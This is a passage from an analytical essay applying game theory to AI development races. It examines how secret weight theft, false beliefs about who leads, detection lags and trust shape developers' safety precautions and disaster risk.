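| 0.4 | Rival | 0.3 | 70% | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | Rival | 0.8 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The most dangerous mistake here is a tiny one. A victim that overestimates its lead by a day will be a day too slow, and the rival, which is still almost 6 months behind, can exploit this only by taking hardly any precautions. As the error grows, the rival has more time to be careful. Its safety level of Δ̂/e − Δ reaches the level the victim would have chosen had it known the truth, Δ/e, when

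Δ̂ = Δ(1 + e).

A false lead above this threshold makes the race safer than the truth would. In the example, the threshold is 0.36, or almost 11 months. After a complete theft, the true lead is zero, so the threshold is also zero and any false lead is safer than a known tie.

The 95% figure needs a caveat, because a rival that overtakes after a tiny error gains only as much as the error. Even a small deterrent, such as a slight fear of being caught, would keep it in second place.

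Overconfidence nearly always lowers the victim's own payoff. At enmity 0.8, the victim would have to believe its lead was 5.8 times its real size before it did better than with the truth. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, by contrast, Johnson and Fowler (2009) present a model of conflict in which players can profit from overrating their own capability. They suggest that overconfidence may help by boosting ambition, persistence or the credibility of a bluff. The results differ because an overconfident player in such a conflict fights harder, while a developer in a race model that overestimates its lead slows down, which usually lowers its payoff.

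### Leads that are larger than they seem

A team that underestimates its lead makes the race more dangerous in a simpler way. Suppose a team is 12 months ahead but thinks it is tied. It takes no precautions and wins, so the risk is 100% instead of the 50% it would have been if the team had known its lead. The team's payoff falls from 0.5 to zero, and its rival's from 0.1 to zero. Nobody gains from this error, whereas the false lead benefits the thief.

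Smaller underestimates do harm in proportion to their size. The team still wins, but with a safety level of Δ̂/e instead of Δ/e, so at enmity 0.8 each month of lead it fails to notice removes 1.25 months of precautions. If it thinks its 12-month lead is only 9 months, the risk of disaster is 62.5%. If it overestimates the same lead by 3 months, the risk is 77.5%, because the rival then wins. Overestimates are thus worse than underestimates when the error is small, but underestimates are worse when the error is large, because a team that greatly overestimates its lead leaves its rival time to be careful.

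Both teams can also make the same mistake. If two equal teams each believe they are 12 months ahead, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If each believes it is 12 months behind, both choose 0.1 and the risk is 90%, which is still slightly lower than in a known tie.

### Adding luck

So far, the thief could win for certain by being a day faster. If luck plays a part and team i's chance of winning is Pᵢ, the earlier best-response condition for a race with decisiveness m becomes

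sᵢ = (1 − e)sⱼ + 1/(m(1 − Pᵢ)).

The victim solves this condition for both teams at once, using the lead it believes it has. The thief solves only its own condition, using the true lead and the safety level the victim actually chose.

With e = 1, µ = 1 and m = 4, the first term disappears. A victim that believes it leads by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.67. It expects its rival to choose 0.40 and gives itself a 63% chance of winning. The thief, which is in fact tied with the victim, chooses 0.59 and wins 58% of the time. The average safety level, weighted by each team's actual chance of winning, is 0.62, so disaster risk is 38%. The table compares this with the other cases and with results at enmity 0.8.

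| Enmity and decisiveness | No information | False lead of 0.4 over an equal rival | Real lead of 0.4 | Known tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.8, no luck | 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| e = 0.8, m = 10 | 27% | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| e = 0.8, m = 5 | 14% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| e = 1, m = 4 | 25% | 38% | 43% | 50% |

The order is the same in every row, except that the false and real leads are equally risky without luck. With luck, the false lead is slightly safer than the real one, because a rival that is 12 months behind takes few precautions and sometimes gets lucky, whereas a thief that has caught up can take more. But luck also shrinks the false lead's advantage over a known tie, because it already makes tied teams more careful. At m = 5, a false lead reduces the risk by 15 percentage points compared with a known tie, down from 50 without luck.

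Small overestimates of a lead are mostly no longer especially dangerous when luck affects who wins. For example, if the true lead is 0.2, the believed lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.8, the mistake raises the risk from 75% to 82.5% without luck. With luck, it lowers the risk from about 70% to 65% at m = 10, and from 79% to 77% at m = 30. The mistake does harm only when the race is extremely decisive. At m = 100, where being one month faster gives a 97% chance of winning, it raises the risk from 78% to 84%. In less decisive races, a slightly overconfident leader gives up only some of its chance of winning, and its extra care outweighs that loss.

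Underestimating a lead is still harmful. At enmity 0.8 and m = 5, a team that is ahead by 0.4 but thinks it is tied chooses a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.69. If only the rival knows the true gap, the risk is 53%, compared with 39% when both teams know it.

A false lead looks worse in a different kind of model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that each country either pauses completely or races with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. In one pattern it describes, called Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races anyway. A false lead can be added to its equations. Suppose that the winner takes everything, a disaster is as bad as a safe victory is good, and technological uncertainty is 0.1 (m = 10). With a real lead of 0.4, the leader pauses, and the laggard races but wins only 8% of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 1%. If a theft has secretly closed the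 gap, the victim still pauses, but the thief now wins 82% of the time and the risk is 12%. If both know they are tied, both race and the risk is 15%.

The false lead is again safer than a known tie, but the theft now raises the risk, because the thief can only pause or race and so cannot choose to be almost as careful as the victim. If real precautions also come in large steps, such as delaying a whole training run, the finding that a theft leaves the risk unchanged is too optimistic.

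### A less careful thief

The analysis so far assumes an unusually responsible thief, one that is as good at safety as its victim, is equally afraid of a disaster, and can cause harm only if it wins. Race models often assume some of this symmetry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes that both players learn about safety at the same rate and leaves unequal investment in safety as an extension.

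There are reasons to doubt that a real thief would be like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people who stole weights would not face the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that encourage developers to deploy their models safely. It also notes that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, so nobody can check how such thieves behave. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that illicitly distilled models, which competitors train on the outputs of someone else's model, lack necessary safeguards. But Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and distillation is not weight theft. A thief that copied the weights would get any alignment training already in them, though not the monitoring and security around the model.

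Suppose the thief is half as good at safety, so each month of precautions gives it only half as much protection. In the race without luck, after a complete theft and with a believed lead of 12 months, the thief still takes just under 15 months of precautions, but these give it a safety level of 0.25. The risk is 75%, compared with 50% without the theft. The thief would still rather win than leave the victim in front, unless its precautions were less than a fifth as effective and it realised this.

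A victim that knew its rival was bad at safety would expect that rival to gain less from winning, so it would take 20 months of precautions instead of 15. If its lead were real, the risk would be 33%. After a complete theft, the thief would also take almost 20 months but reach a safety level of only 0.33, so the risk would be 67%. Theft by a less skilled rival makes the race more dangerous whether or not the victim knows of the rival's weakness.

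Suppose the thief fears disaster less than its victim does, valuing it at 0.1 instead of 0, while a safe victory by its rival is still worth 0.2 to it. After a complete theft, the thief still takes just under 15 months of precautions, because it prefers to win safely and the victim is slow enough to let it. With luck in the model, at m = 5, the risk rises only from 35% to 36%.

The same rival would be far more dangerous if there had been no theft. If it really is 12 months behind a leader that takes 15 months of precautions, it can win by taking just under 3 months of its own. Winning this way is worth about 0.19 to it, compared with 0.15 for staying behind, so it overtakes and the risk of disaster is 90%. The leader was right about its lead but overestimated how much its rival feared a disaster. Had it known, it would have limited its precautions to 13.5 months, kept its rival behind and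 faced a risk of 55%. Mathematically, less fear of disaster works like more enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may fear disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

The loser's precautions may matter too. If both teams' precautions count equally, with enmity at 0.8, µ = 1 and m = 5, every case becomes riskier. The risk is 48% with no information, 57% with a false lead of 0.4, and 70% with either a real lead of 0.4 or a known tie. The false lead is comparatively safe here because the victim's precautions count even when it loses.

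Wrong information would be more dangerous than true information if the thief took no precautions whatever its victim did. In the partial theft in the race without luck, the victim is 6 months ahead but believes it is 12 months ahead. It takes 15 months of precautions, so the reckless thief wins and a disaster is certain. A victim that knew its true lead and what kind of rival it faced would take 6 months of precautions and win, with an 80% risk of disaster. Against a careful thief, by contrast, the same false belief lowered the risk from 75% to 70%.

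## General results on missing, secret and wrong information in contests

In the race models, two developers who correctly learn that they are level can both end up worse off than before they knew. On average, this cannot happen to someone who decides alone, because they can always ignore a useless signal. Blackwell developed this observation into a theorem in the early 1950s, and *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) restates it. Under the theorem, one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if adding random errors to its signals could reproduce the other's signals. For example, a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time is at least as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because reversing a random quarter of its predictions would make it right 70% of the time.

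Blackwell's theorem assumes that the user knows how accurate the forecast is. Someone who fully trusts a forecast that is right only 30% of the time would often do better with no forecast. So the theorem's guarantee covers missing information but not wrong information, even for someone with no competitors.

### Information that others know about

In a game, players may respond to what another player knows. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* gives an example that can be told as a story about a hidden coin. Ben can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet. At the same time, Anna, who cannot see the coin, decides whether to trust Ben or guard against him. The table gives Anna's payoff first, then Ben's.

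| | Ben does not bet | Ben bets correctly | Ben bets wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna trusts | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Anna guards | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Ben has not seen the coin, he would win a bet only half the time, so he does better by not betting, whatever Anna does. Anna can therefore trust him, and both get 2. If Ben has seen the coin and Anna knows it, she expects him to bet correctly and guards against him, and both get 1. Ben is therefore better off not looking if Anna would know. But if he looks without her knowing, she still trusts him, and he gets 3 while she gets nothing.

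Wrong information leads to a worse result than any of these. If Ben secretly looks at the coin but misreads it, he bets with confidence and both of them get 0.

Anna's own error matters less, because a false belief does harm only when it changes what someone does. She should trust Ben if she thinks the chance that he has looked is below 50%. Suppose he looks 40% of the time and she puts the figure at 2%. She would have trusted him even if she had known the true figure, so the mistake doesn't lower her payoff. If he looks 60% of the time, the same 2% estimate lowers her average payoff from 1 to 0.8.

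Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, also credit Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that public information may leave all parties worse off on average. For example, two farmers who know that a flood will destroy one of their harvests, but not whose, can agree to share the surviving harvest. If they learn from a forecast whose harvest will be destroyed before they agree, the other farmer will refuse to share, and both lose the insurance they could have had. Two developers who do not know whether they are level or far apart lose something similar when they learn that they are level.

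Kamien, Tauman and Zamir's *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (1990) studies an outsider, called the maven, who does not play the game but knows things that matter to the players and can steer the outcome by choosing what to reveal. An auditor who discovered a theft of model weights would be in this position. By telling only the owner, the auditor could avoid the known tie in which both sides drop all precautions.

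*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that, unless there are limits on which changes are allowed, almost any game can be changed slightly in a way that gives players more information and lowers their payoffs. Lehrer and Rosenberg point out an exception for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, more information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff. AI races are not zero-sum, because a disaster hurts both sides.

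Even in simple contests, the effect of information may depend on details that nobody has measured. *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) studies players whose chances of winning depend on their shares of total effort. Whether public information helps or hurts them depends on the curvature of the cost of effort, meaning how quickly the cost of each extra unit rises as effort increases.

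### The value of secrecy

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the standard argument that information can hurt. That argument compares the equilibria of a game where a player has the information and a game where the player does not, and the other players know which game they are in. Neyman instead places both situations inside a single larger game. If only one player's information improves there, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. For example, when Ben looks secretly, Anna behaves exactly as before, so he is in effect deciding alone and Blackwell's guarantee applies to him.

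A thief who copies a model's weights gains a better model and learns that the gap has closed. The thief gains even more if the owner doesn't know about the theft. The table shows how much more in a race with luck, where enmity is 0.8, decisiveness is 5 and the owner was 12 months ahead before any theft.

| Situation | Owner's payoff | Rival's payoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.49 | 0.24 | 39% |
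| Theft that both know about | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Theft that only the rival knows about | 0.36 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Theft that the owner has discovered in secret | 0.38 | 0.34 | 40% |
| No theft, but the owner secretly believes there was one | 0.47 | 0.18 | 45% |

About two thirds of the rival's gain from a secret theft comes from the secrecy. In a race without luck, the entire gain comes from the secrecy, because if both sides know they are tied, the rival ends up with nothing, which is less than it had before the theft.

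The owner has its own reason to keep quiet, because discovering the theft in secret raises its payoff slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38, while announcing the discovery would lower it to 0.30. But Neyman's result rules out harm only to the player who learns something. Once the owner knows of the theft, it speeds up, and the risk to everyone else rises from 35% to 40%.

A false alarm hurts the owner about as much as a correct discovery helps it, so acting on a suspicion benefits the owner only if the suspicion is more likely right than wrong. Both are harmful for the world. The false alarm raises the disaster risk from 39% to 45%, because the owner gives up precautions it had time to take.

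The value of information becomes harder to predict when players disagree about the odds without realising it. In a class of games studied by Teneketzis and Castanon, each player has its own estimate of which of two games they are playing and wrongly assumes that the other shares it. In one case that meets their conditions, a player expects an average payoff of 6 if neither player knows which game it is, 8 if it learns this secretly, and 5 if its rival knows that it has learned it. The rival's corresponding payoffs are 2.5, 4 and 4.5. Learning openly therefore hurts the informed player and helps its rival, which never happens in these games when the players share the same odds.

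### When the better-informed player loses

*Informational Aspects of Conflict* (Wärneryd, 2010) describes contests over a prize that is worth the same to both players, but only one of them knows its value. The uninformed player wins more often but earns less.

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 5 or 90, only one of the two players knows which, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. In equilibrium, the uninformed player always spends 10, while the informed player spends 20 when the prize is large and nothing when it is small. The uninformed player wins two thirds of the contests, including all of those over the small prize, but earns only 7.5 on average, compared with 20 for its rival. If both were uninformed, or both informed, each would earn about 11.9 on average. Each player therefore wants the information, but if both get it, neither earns more than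 if both lacked it.

In Awaya and Krishna's model of a research race, the better-informed firm may win less often and earn less on average than its rival. An established firm and a startup compete for an innovation that may be impossible. If it is possible, each firm has the same chance of success at any moment while it keeps paying for research, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm starts with a private clue about whether the innovation is possible, and the established firm's clue is more reliable. Both firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success. A firm that quits cannot return, and its rival sees it leave.

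An established firm with a discouraging clue quits early. It doesn't wait to find out what the startup knows, because the startup's clue is imprecise and would be revealed too late. The established firm's exit makes the startup more pessimistic, but the startup may carry on alone if its own clue was encouraging. In every other case the two firms stop together and have equal chances, so the startup does better overall.

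For example, suppose the innovation has a 50% chance of being possible, the established firm's clue is right 80% of the time and the startup's 70%, and research is worth paying for only while a firm puts the chance above 20%. A bad clue lowers the established firm's estimate to 20%, so it quits at once. If the startup has a good clue, it still puts the chance at 37% after seeing the established firm quit, so it continues. In this equilibrium the startup wins about 23% of the time and the established firm 19%.

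Awaya and Krishna show that the established firm would still be worse off if it made itself less informed. Its disadvantage comes from learning less from its rival than its rival learns from it. When they change the model so that firms cannot see each other quit, the better-informed firm earns more again. An owner that is sure of its lead likewise has little reason to study its rival, while a thief has strong reason to study the owner. The comparison is limited because the established firm's confidence rests on good evidence, unlike the robbed owner's.

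*On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) distinguishes between uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about what others will do. A player who knows more about the facts can earn less because it is more uncertain about its rival's behaviour. A successful thief avoids both kinds of uncertainty because it knows the true gap and what the victim believes.

### Overrating yourself or underrating a rival

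A player can overestimate itself or underestimate its rival, and the two errors do not always have the same effect. Wärneryd's basic contest shows why. Two equally able players compete for a prize worth 1, effort costs 1 per unit, and each player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If both have correct beliefs, each spends 0.25. The table shows what happens if one player is mistaken and assumes that its rival shares its beliefs, while the rival knows about the mistake.

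| What the player wrongly believes | Its effort | Its chance of winning | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Its effort costs half as much as it really does | 0.44 | 67% | 0.22 |
| Its effort counts for twice as much as it really does | 0.22 | 47% | 0.249 |
| Its rival is half as able as it really is | 0.22 | 47% | 0.249 |

An overconfident player tries harder if it underestimates what effort costs it, but less hard if it overestimates how effective its effort is. It also tries less hard if it underrates an equal rival, but it may try harder if it underrates a much stronger one. For example, if the rival's effort costs a quarter as much as the player's own, a player that knows this spends only 0.16, because it has little hope of winning. If it thinks the rival's effort costs half as much as its own, it spends 0.22.

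In a race model, "effort" means giving up precautions for speed. A team that overrates its capability slows down, as it would if it wrongly believed it was ahead, but one that overrates its own safety speeds up because rushing seems less risky. One developer could easily make both mistakes. In the race where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that overestimates its system's safety by some amount cuts its precautions by the same amount.

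For a developer that thinks it knows both capabilities, overrating itself and underrating its rival are the same mistake about its lead. The two errors have different effects when it knows only its own capability. At enmity 0.8, a team with a capability of 0.7 that believes it has 0.9 raises its safety level from 0.39 to 0.5. If it instead believes that rivals' capabilities range only up to 0.8 when they range up to 1, its safety level stays the same, because the formula for that level does not contain the range. A narrower range makes a cut in precautions more likely to reverse the result, but it also makes the team more likely to win without the cut, and the two effects cancel.

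*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) offers some evidence against the idea that favourites relax. It analysed 4,776 professional darts matches. Theory predicts that both players do worse as the gap in skill widens. Weaker players did, but stronger players did moderately better. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke in close matches, or fear the regret of losing to someone much weaker. The result is a reason to doubt that leaders automatically slacken. However, the skill gaps were real and known, and a darts player cannot use a lead to improve safety, so the result is weak evidence about leaders who can slow down to take precautions.

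### Whether experience corrects a false belief

Some false beliefs persist because acting on them keeps contrary evidence from appearing. Suppose a leading developer wrongly thinks that slowing down would let its rival overtake it. It therefore never slows down and never learns that it is wrong. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs match everything it observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

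A victim that wrongly believes it is ahead is more likely to discover the mistake, because it expects to win and then often loses. In a single decisive race, the loss comes too late to help. In a series of smaller races, such as successive product releases, losses could reveal the mistake in time, but they are weak evidence because luck also affects who wins. With enmity at 0.8 and decisiveness at 5, a victim that believes it is 12 months ahead expects to win 67% of races, but it actually wins 41% against an equal rival. Suppose the victim sees only who wins, and the situation repeats unchanged. If it initially gives theft a 10% chance, it would need about 16 races, on average, to raise that estimate to 50%. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, it would need about 66.

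A victim that never considers theft as an explanation will not discover it, however many races it runs. Its beliefs settle on the best-fitting explanation among those it does consider, and economists call the resulting steady state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Suppose the victim never doubts its lead and is unsure only how much luck matters. A developer that is ahead should win at least half the time, so a pure coin toss fits the victim's 41% win rate best. Rushing gains nothing in a coin toss, so the victim switches to full precautions. The thief can then slow down too, to about 25 months of precautions, and wins 69% of the time. The victim now wins less often, but a coin toss is still the best fit of the explanations it considers.

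This wrong conclusion lowers the risk of disaster from 35% to 11%. It even raises the victim's payoff, from 0.36 to 0.43, because the victim's slowness makes the thief more careful. If the victim had drawn the right conclusion and said so, the risk would have risen to 50%. Like the other false-lead results, this result depends on the thief taking precautions when it has time.

A robbed owner could also pay to check what its rival is doing. Wärneryd describes a result by Morgan and Várdy about contests in which one player moves first and the other can pay a small fee to see that move. In equilibrium, the second player never pays, however small the fee, because it already predicts the move correctly. Wärneryd leaves open whether this result is an insight or shows a flaw in the idea of equilibrium. The robbed owner will not pay either, even though its prediction about its rival is wrong.

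Conflict researchers have asked why mistaken confidence persists once both sides act on it. Wärneryd cites an argument by Fey and Ramsay that two states facing each other on the battlefield should realise that at least one of them has misjudged its chances, because they could not both want to fight if both had judged correctly. The argument depends on each side seeing what the other has chosen, which a developer cannot do when its rival works in secret.

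As in the race without luck, the thief's unexpected care could reveal the theft. In the series of races above, before the owner blames luck, it expects its rival to take about 13 months of precautions, but the thief takes about 19. Teneketzis and Castanon find that an uninformed player may never notice that its opponent sees the game differently. If the player sees a move that its own model cannot explain, it can conclude only that the opponent has either a different model or secret information. To tell which, the owner would need evidence about the theft itself, such as signs of copying in its own systems, or a capability in the rival's AI model that the rival could hardly have developed alone. An owner that first put the chance of theft at 1 in 10,000 would need four independent clues, each ten times more likely if there had been a theft, to consider theft about as likely as not.

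## Models of races that unfold over time

In the static models, each team chooses its precautions once and learns what its rival chose only when the race is over. Real developers can wait for better safety techniques, watch their rivals and change course. A developer that has misjudged its lead may also discover the error while it still has time to respond. Economists and political scientists have written several models that allow for some of this. None includes a false belief about who is ahead, so the effect of such a belief has to be inferred from their equations.

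### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to be the first to use a dangerous technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has some chance of rising by a level. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and wins without risk. Below that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state's payoff falls by e, the enmity in the earlier models, if it loses the race, and both states' payoffs fall by 1 if there is a disaster. Each state can see the other's level.

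A laggard at level 1 has no safer version to use, so it must either gamble on its crude technology or wait. It gambles if enmity is high and the crude technology works well. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the laggard can then get the same performance at less risk. Otherwise the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard then has a version it is willing to use. At very low enmity, however, both states wait until the technology is safe, so there is no risk whether or not the laggard catches up.

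Suppose that enmity is 0.85, and that the most powerful version a state can build causes a disaster in 11% of attempts and the safer version in 1%. An attempt ends the race, by victory or disaster, 35% of the time with level-2 performance and 20% of the time with level-1 performance. New knowledge arrives too slowly to matter. More than half of the laggard's race-ending attempts are disasters, but losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, so it deploys anyway. The leader does not want to leave the outcome to a reckless rival, so it deploys its most powerful version first. The overall disaster risk is 38%. If both states are at level 2 and know it, each can use the safer version, and the risk is 5%.

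If the laggard secretly steals what the leader knows, the victim still expects a desperate rival and deploys its most powerful version. The thief's best response is to do the same, and the risk is 31%. That is slightly lower than with a real gap, but six times as high as in a known tie. In the static model, a false lead was safer than a known tie because believing it was ahead made the victim more cautious, whereas in this example that belief makes it hurry. An underestimated lead is also less harmful here than in the static model. A leader that wrongly thinks its rival is level uses the safer version, and the risk falls from 38% to 30%, even though the laggard still chooses the riskier option.

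The comparison with a known tie assumes that the states reach the equilibrium with the lowest risk, the one Stafford and colleagues concentrate on. Two evenly matched states could also get stuck in an equilibrium where both use the powerful version, with a risk of 31%, and learning the truth would then gain them nothing.

Errors matter less at lower enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits and the leader uses its safer version, so the risk is about 5% whether the gap is real, false or absent. The theft changes only who is likely to win. At 0.05, both states wait for level 3 whatever they believe about the gap.

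### How far two firms will go

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms will stop developing a technology that may destroy them both. The firms advance at the same speed, and one that stops cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. The chance of this disaster, called the hazard, depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and it falls to zero once both have stopped.

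Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The hazard eventually grows as large as the rate at which a firm's profits would rise if it continued while its rival stood still. If one firm stops at that point, the other would gain nothing by continuing alone, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the race there, and neither goes further in any equilibrium.

In one of the paper's examples, the value of the market to a firm grows at a rate of 30% per year of progress, and the firm's share of it depends on how far ahead it is. When two firms are level and one moves ahead while the other stays still, its profits rise at a total rate of 80% a year. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40%, reaching 80% after about 3.5 years, which is the upper limit on where the firms stop. The lower limit, where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the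 start, is about 1.9 years. Two firms that go all the way to the upper limit have a 78% chance of disaster on the way.

Fudenberg and Koh describe the upper limit as the choice of an imaginary firm that persistently and wrongly believes its rival is about to stop. This firm is too optimistic about continuing, because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that in fact keeps pace. It serves only to locate the limit, and the two firms in the model have correct beliefs about each other. They go no further than the imaginary firm because its belief comes true at the limit, where a firm that stops does cause its rival to stop. The result is therefore not evidence about how mistaken developers behave. It also concerns a belief about what a rival will do next, whereas a false lead is a belief about where the rival is now.

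### Slow news and distrust

The argument fails if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Until the other firm notices, the one that stopped loses ground and the danger continues. If the average detection lag is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

The paper gives an example in which disaster comes after one year of racing on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the firms discount future profits at 10%. Each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits if both stop, but only about 1.2 years' worth if both race. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this long, even though disaster usually comes much sooner, because a 15-year lag still leaves about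 a 6% chance that the rival notices in time, and lasting safety is worth enough to justify stopping first at those odds.

With shorter lags, both firms in this example eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each still prefers to stop second, so they may both wait a while for the other to stop first. When detection is fast, the expected overrun is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table shows results for the same example when trust is about 8%.

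| Average detection lag | What willing firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Either stop together at once or race forever |
| Between 7 and 28 months | Race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Often stop, though they may still race forever |

As detection gets faster, it first rules out the good outcome, in which both firms stop, and later makes it possible again. This happens because firms can stop in two ways. The first is to stop together on a known date, but each firm is then tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, that means a long and dangerous wait, so a firm does better to stop on trust. When detection is faster, the wait is shorter and less dangerous, so both firms wait and neither stops. The second way is for one firm to stop first and hope that the other follows. This becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, and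 even with instant detection, two willing firms may race forever up to 30% of the time. In this example, faster detection backfires only if trust is between about 7% and 12%, and above that range it only helps.

The model assumes that firms know what share of firms is willing to stop, but firms can misjudge this too. If two willing firms each give the other only a 4% chance of being willing, they will race to certain disaster however fast the news travels, and each gets 1.2 years' worth of profits instead of 10. If a firm wrongly trusts its rival and stops first, and the rival never stops, the firm gets about 0.7 years' worth instead of 1.2. So a developer can lose much more by wrongly believing that its rival is unwilling to stop than by wrongly believing that it is willing, at least when disaster is this likely.

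### Pausing, pacing and hidden progress

In that model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the upper limit no longer holds if it can. In a second paper by the same economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is how far it has got, measured in months or years of full-speed work. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1, and sets a threshold below which capabilities are safe. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, even if both firms have paused.

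In a racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In a pacing equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other and have reached the threshold advance along it together at speed g, without risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. If the leader is not too far above the threshold, it pauses until either safety or its rival has caught up, although it sometimes races a little further first.

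Which equilibria exist depends on the hazard above the threshold. Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed, that a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year, and that its rival's development lowers them at 50%. If the hazard is below 25% a year, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 25% and 50%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 50%, the firms can still pace in equilibrium, but they cannot both race forever. A higher hazard therefore favours restraint, as do faster safety research and more patience.

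*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes instead that the size of a catastrophe has no effect on when developers deploy. Its players choose between deploying first and letting a rival deploy at the same level of risk. A catastrophe would hurt them equally either way, so its size doesn't affect their choice. In the pacing model, a leader that slows down can lead to an outcome where nobody takes the risk. The conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about whether one developer's restraint leads to restraint by the other, and a developer has to act on what it believes about that. In one of the pacing model's examples, a leader right on the safety threshold does slightly better by racing if its rival will always race, but it waits if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up.

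The deployment lag described earlier, L, determines how large a lead a firm can build in secret. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains 1 − g per unit of time, so its lead is L(1 − g) when the rival sees the first sign of racing. With a lag of 6 months and safety advancing at half speed (g = 0.5), the lead is 3 months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it cannot exceed full speed, so it never recovers the 3 months.

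Pacing can survive a longer lag when the hazard is higher. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 60% a year, the longest tolerable lag is about 7 months at a hazard of 30%, 16 months at 35% and 46 months at 45%. Above 50%, pacing can survive any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even with a head start. The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside them and track their internal models.

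### A stolen lead in a paced race

Neither paper considers theft, but one can infer how it would affect a pacing equilibrium. Suppose that a rival has copied the weights of a leader on the safety threshold and is now level with it, but the leader still believes it is 12 months of full-speed work ahead. The leader advances at half speed and expects the rival, at full speed, to take 24 months to draw level.

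The rival ought to slow down now, but the victim does not know that. The victim thinks the rival is behind, and a firm that is behind is supposed to race, so it sees nothing wrong if the rival keeps racing. If the rival can conceal its models' capabilities, then after 24 months it is 12 months ahead of the victim and 12 months above the safety threshold. In general, the concealed lead grows to the size of the victim's error. A detection lag adds L(1 − g) to the lead, so a 6-month lag would bring it to 15 months.

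The thief would profit from this if it could benefit from its hidden models, for example by using them internally. At a hazard of 35% a year, pacing lasts only if neither firm can race unnoticed for more than 16 months, and the thief can do so for at least 24. If hidden models are as dangerous as released ones, the chance of a disaster in those 24 months is about 50%. If both firms had known they were level, they could have paced together at no risk.

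This weakens one of the main conclusions from the static models, that a false lead is safer than a known tie. Once firms can watch and respond to each other, they can most easily slow down together when they know they are tied. Knowing this no longer forces them to race, though they still may, since racing and slowing down together are both equilibria at this level of hazard.

The example probably exaggerates how long a thief could hide. In the paper, a model earns nothing until the firm releases it after the fixed lag. Under those rules, the victim would see a rival model as good as its own within 6 months, and the thief would be only 3 months ahead. To get the larger lead, the thief would have to hold back its best models and forgo the revenue, which a state might accept more readily than a company. A mistaken belief about who is ahead also makes no difference when the hazard is so low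 that both firms would race anyway.

A victim that finds out it was misled can at least resume full speed. If stopping were irreversible, as in *Racing to Ruin*, finding out would not help it. Real pauses are partly reversible, because a developer can restart a delayed training run but may already have lost staff, customers or access to chips.

### When a state pauses on a false lead

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states competing to build superintelligence each decide once whether to race or pause. The model has no time dimension, but it shows most clearly how a mistaken state might pause alone. It predicts one of four outcomes, depending on the gap between the states and on how much harm losing control of a superintelligence would do relative to the value of winning.

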